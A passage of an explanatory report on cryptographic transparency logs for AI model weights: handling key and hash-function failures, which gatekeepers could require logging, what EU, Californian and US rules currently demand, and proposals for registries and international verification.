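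Models don't expire, so an AI log would have to keep its old entries available. It could still start a new shard every year. At 4 gigabytes a year, the log would take more than 250 years to reach the Internet Archive's limit.

Closing a shard properly would also protect it if its signing key were stolen later. To close its 2027 shard, for example, an operator would sign a final tree head, ask witnesses to countersign it and enter the final root in the 2028 shard. Users' software would then store that root and accept a 2027 entry only with an inclusion proof leading to it. A thief who stole the 2027 key in 2035 could sign a backdated tree head, but the software would reject it because its root would not match the stored one.

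Browsers were more lenient when an attacker compromised a certificate log's key in 2020. They retired the log but kept counting its old receipts towards the required number, even though the attacker could have forged some. Ayer considered this acceptable because every certificate also needed a receipt from a log in good standing. A model with proof from only one log would not have this protection.

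Operators also need to be ready to replace a whole signature scheme, because the one they use could be broken. Rainbow, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a finalist in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Ward Beullens (2022) then showed in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* how to recover a secret key at Rainbow's lowest security level, and NIST did not select Rainbow. The attack did not affect certificate logs, which sign with older schemes such as ECDSA.

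The safest preparation is to sign every tree head with two unrelated schemes and have users' software require both signatures, so that an attacker would have to break both schemes. IPng Networks already publishes two kinds of key for its test witnesses, one conventional and one designed to resist quantum computers, and plans to replace the keys every year.

A failure of SHA-256 would be harder to repair, because new signatures can't help if two different files have the same hash. No one has published a practical attack on SHA-256, but the older SHA-1 failed this way in 2017, when researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Cryptographers had known since 2005 that such an attack was possible in theory, so users had years to switch, but a failure of SHA-256 might come with less warning.

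A log operator could rebuild its tree with a new hash function but could not rehash the models, because it doesn't have them. Publishers or hubs would have to rehash the models while SHA-256 was still secure. Otherwise, a dishonest publisher could prepare two checkpoints with the same SHA-256 hash, log one and later claim to have logged the other. Publishers could avoid rehashing in a hurry by logging a second hash, from an unrelated function, from the start. For large models, this should add little time, because the computer spends most of the hashing time reading the file from disk and could compute both hashes in a single pass.

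## What would make developers use a log?

Nobody can yet make AI developers log their models the way browsers made certificate authorities log certificates. Almost every public website needs its certificate to work in a handful of browsers, so Chrome's logging requirement alone changed the whole industry. A model can reach people through a hub, an app, an API, a rented server or a copied file, and no single company controls all those routes.

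Browser makers had another advantage, because a site owner whose certificate fails loses visitors at once and can usually get a new one within minutes. Someone who has chosen and downloaded a model wants it to run, so they may turn off a check that gets in the way. Pressure on AI developers would therefore have to come from several gatekeepers, each covering some of the routes.

### Who could refuse an unlogged model?

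A hub could reject any upload without a valid signature and inclusion proof. Meiklejohn and colleagues want hubs to act first, because the frameworks and other software that models depend on are still changing. The upload tool could sign each model automatically, as in Kaggle's prototype, and the hub could then mark the model as verified. The hub would have to pay for hashing every upload.

Experience with software packages suggests that requiring signatures works better than making them optional. Maven Central, a registry of Java packages, requires a signature on every package, while the Python Package Index made signatures optional and later dropped them. But a rule at upload can't ensure that users check the signatures. It also wouldn't cover closed models or files published elsewhere, and a hub that acted alone might lose publishers to a less strict rival.

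Loading software, which reads a model's weights into memory, is the closest equivalent to a browser. It could refuse any file without a valid proof, wherever the file came from. However, much of this software is open source, so users can remove the check or switch to another program. The check would also need an exception for private models, because a company may load its own unreleased checkpoints many times a day. Anyone could use that exception to run an unlogged download. The main drawbacks would be the time spent hashing and complaints from users whose quantised or fine-tuned copies no longer loaded.

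A cloud platform could refuse to start a program whose model fails the check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a working example, the model validation operator. It is an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines in units called pods. (It has nothing to do with a log operator.) It works as follows:

1. The customer records where the model and its signature are stored and who should have signed it.
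2. The customer puts a label on each pod that needs the check.
3. When Kubernetes creates a labelled pod, the add-on inserts a small program that runs first and verifies the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the main program starts. Otherwise the pod doesn't start.

The add-on checks only pods with the label, so the customer decides what it checks. It also accepts ordinary certificates and keys, which don't require a log entry. Sigstore called the add-on an early proof of concept when announcing it. Hashing could also make the checks slow. If a company started Llama-3.1-405B 100 times on machines like the one Meiklejohn and colleagues tested, the checks would take about 54 hours of machine time in total.

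A cloud company could require such a check for the models in its own catalogue. That would help with cases like the abandoned account names that Unit 42 took over, if the company recorded which signer to expect. But customers who rent whole machines can run what they like, and some of the largest developers have their own data centres.

Large buyers could get developers of closed models to use a log, which hubs and loading software can't do. A bank or a government department could refuse to sign a contract unless the developer logged a hash of the model, gave notice of changes and let an auditor check the servers. The buyer would have to spend staff time on this and might lose its preferred supplier. Such contracts wouldn't help people who use free models, and even a large buyer may have little influence over a developer with few competitors.

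An insurer could refuse cover for unlogged models, charge more for them or reject claims involving them. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, lists insurers among those who already ask organisations which AI systems they run and what data goes into them. After an accident, a log entry would help an insurer establish which checkpoint the customer had agreed to use. But insurers would need evidence that logging reduces losses before they could sensibly adjust premiums for it, and they could not put this pressure on developers who don't buy insurance.

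Governments could keep unlogged models off the market or fine their developers. They have the widest reach, but would still miss anonymous publishers and many foreign ones, whose files people can download from abroad. They would also need staff who could tell useful entries from empty ones.

### What the rules require now

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to name the large public datasets the developer used and list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

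The template doesn't require any hashes. For text, developers choose one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer could add or remove millions of documents without having to change the summary. Each new version of the summary should link to earlier ones, but the developer keeps them on its own website, where it could alter them. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these rules, will not check whether a developer used a particular work.

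The European Commission also recommends that developers answer questions from rights holders about domains missing from the list. A zero-knowledge set could let rights holders check those answers. It would suit domain names better than articles, because a domain name has one standard spelling and no near-duplicates. The developer could still leave a scraped domain out of the set, so an outsider would need evidence about the scraping itself to detect a false answer.

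The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers does include a hash. Its *Model Documentation Form* has a field for any available evidence of a model's authenticity, such as "a secure hash if binaries are distributed". For a hosted model, a web address is enough, although the developer can change the model behind it at any time. The form makes this evidence available to the AI Office and national authorities on request, but not to companies that build products on the model, even though those companies could use the hash to check their copies.

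The form also misses many of the models where a hash would be most useful. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the form doesn't cover free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the code. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, and all four have released weights for download.

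Companies that signed must keep old versions of the form for ten years, as Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* explains. They must also protect the information from what the law firm Freshfields calls "unintended alterations". A transparency log would expose deliberate alterations as well.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for the weights, the source code and access to the servers that host the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

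These powers would let the Commission hash the weights on a provider's servers and compare the result with a log, which no outsider can do now. The Commission can also make a provider switch off any logging that would reveal the evaluators' activity, which would make it harder for the provider to show them a special version of the model. But the access rules don't require evaluators to record a hash, and no rule requires a public log entry that the hash could be compared with.

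The Act separately requires high-risk systems, such as some used in education and law enforcement, to keep records of their activity. These are private records of a system in use, not public logs of models. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

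California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. As enacted in 2024, the law doesn't require a hash, a commitment or an append-only record.

The strongest wording comes from voluntary guidance. In the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies recommend hashes, digital signatures and an "immutable, append-only ledger of data changes". The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced the guidance in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice.

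The ledger doesn't have to be public either. The agencies expect it to help prevent any single party from changing data unnoticed, but an organisation with the only copy could rebuild the whole ledger without anyone noticing. The NSA and its partners also advise buyers to consider requiring a certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate wouldn't cover poisoned data that the developer had missed.

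| Text | Binding? | Hash or commitment | Append-only record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | Yes | No | No, but new versions link to old ones |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Voluntary | Hash of a distributed model, where available | No, but signatories keep old versions for ten years |
| California's AB 2013 | Yes | No | No |
| US and allied guidance | No | Recommended | Recommended, but need not be public |

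### Proposals for stronger rules

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a register of its most advanced models. Developers would have to register a model before deployment and review the entry twice a year. The government could fine those who didn't, but the main pressure would come from customers, because businesses would face fines for using an unregistered model. McKernon and colleagues compare this rule with banks' duty to check their customers' identities. They also suggest giving registered developers a digital certificate like those websites have.

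This would create the gatekeeper that AI lacks, at least for business customers. But the proposal's summary of what an entry should contain lists a model's size, computing power, training data and test results, and no hash. A customer could check that a model's name was registered, but not that the model they were using was the registered one. A hash would let them check this for downloadable models, and attestations or inspections could do so for hosted ones.

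A log could also let an auditor prove that a developer or an official had changed an entry in the register. McKernon and colleagues want most of the register's contents to stay confidential, so the government could log a salted commitment to each entry instead of the entry itself.

An agreement between rival countries would need more than a register, because a government might help its own companies to cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe six ways to check compliance:

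- security features built into AI chips
- network taps that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

A full version of any one of the six methods should be able to verify compliance without the others, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but their success would depend on how loyal the conspirators were and how well they lied. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers have done much more work on them.

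Their analysis also shows a limit of any logging rule. Verifiers have to confirm that declared training runs were as described and rule out undeclared runs in both known and undeclared data centres. A log can help only with the first task. Measuring a data centre's power use might reveal a run that the developer never logged.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published for comment, makes commitments part of the agreement itself. One of its example rules would require developers to commit every checkpoint, and the training data used along the way, to at least one independent body. The hashes would come from network taps:

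1. The taps hash the traffic between machines and send the other country signed hashes, while the developer keeps the data.
2. The other country later picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The developer loads the matching data into an isolated computer that both sides have secured.
4. The computer reports only what the two sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the work followed the rules.

The draft's target is a cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. The scheme relies on deterrence, so the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught must exceed the gain from cheating. If a country caught cheating would lose 20 times what it stood to gain, a detection rate just above 5% would be enough. But a mismatch could also come from a faulty bit, like the one that ruined DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. The two countries would need to agree in advance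 how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise, a country that cheated could blame the equipment, or an honest mistake could end the agreement.

Reilly proposes a register for organisations that use AI. Each entry would describe one system, with a separate salted commitment for every field, so that the organisation could show a regulator one field and keep the rest private. The organisation would also sign periodic statements of what the register was supposed to cover. If investigators then found an unlisted system, they could use those statements to show that the organisation had broken its promise.

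This proposal has no official standing. It is an individual Internet-Draft from August 2026, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and it expires in February 2027 unless Reilly renews it. Its first page is labeled "Standards Track" because Reilly wants it to become a standard, but the IETF hasn't approved it. Reilly's related drafts, including one on proving that a developer respected website owners' wishes about AI use, are also marked as work in progress. SCITT is much further along, but it doesn't require anyone to log a model either.

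### Should logging be compulsory?

One objection is that the tools aren't ready. Meiklejohn and colleagues say the most reasonable case against their position includes this objection, the cost, and the possibility that open models face more urgent problems. They reply that hubs can start before the rest of the software settles, and that signing adds little time to the hashing. Later events support both sides. SCITT has become a standard, but the signing tool has had a serious bug and Sigstore has delayed the move to its new log.

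That is a good reason not to write a particular product into law, but a weaker reason to postpone all requirements, because SHA-256 and Merkle trees are old and well understood. A law could require a large developer to publish a hash by a certain date in a log that outsiders can copy, without specifying the software.

Mandatory logging could also burden small publishers. A hobbyist who releases ten quantised versions of a model would need ten entries, and the signatures might make their email address permanently public. Hubs could handle both problems by signing automatically and offering pseudonyms. A law could also exempt small publishers. Similarly, the EU lets small companies list fewer domains, and McKernon and colleagues would register only the most advanced models. The exemption would leave gaps, since small models can contain backdoors too, but hubs' own rules could cover many of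 those models.

False assurance is the more serious objection, because better tools and exemptions don't remove it. A developer forced to log something could log a valid hash of the wrong file and advertise its compliance. Reilly thinks the most likely failure of such records is "assurance overreading", in which people take a verified entry as proof that a system is well run. The draft therefore advises software makers not to describe verified records as "compliant", "approved" or "safe".

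Careful wording would help users, but it wouldn't stop a developer from lying. Without inspections, a legal duty to log would mostly produce accurate records of claims that might be false. The duty would be worth much more if regulators also inspected some entries and punished false ones. The EU already has the power to inspect, and a log would give its evaluators a fixed claim to test.

Compulsory checks also give power to whoever runs them. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate control, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The same safeguard would suit a logging law, because a government that could block unlogged models might also pressure a log operator to reject models the government dislikes.

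Chrome introduced its requirement gradually, starting with a single kind of certificate, and AI rules could be phased in the same way. Hubs could start by signing uploads automatically, and governments could start by requiring only the largest developers to log commitments before training. Those commitments are the most urgent because a developer can hash a finished checkpoint at any time but can't make up for a missing commitment later.
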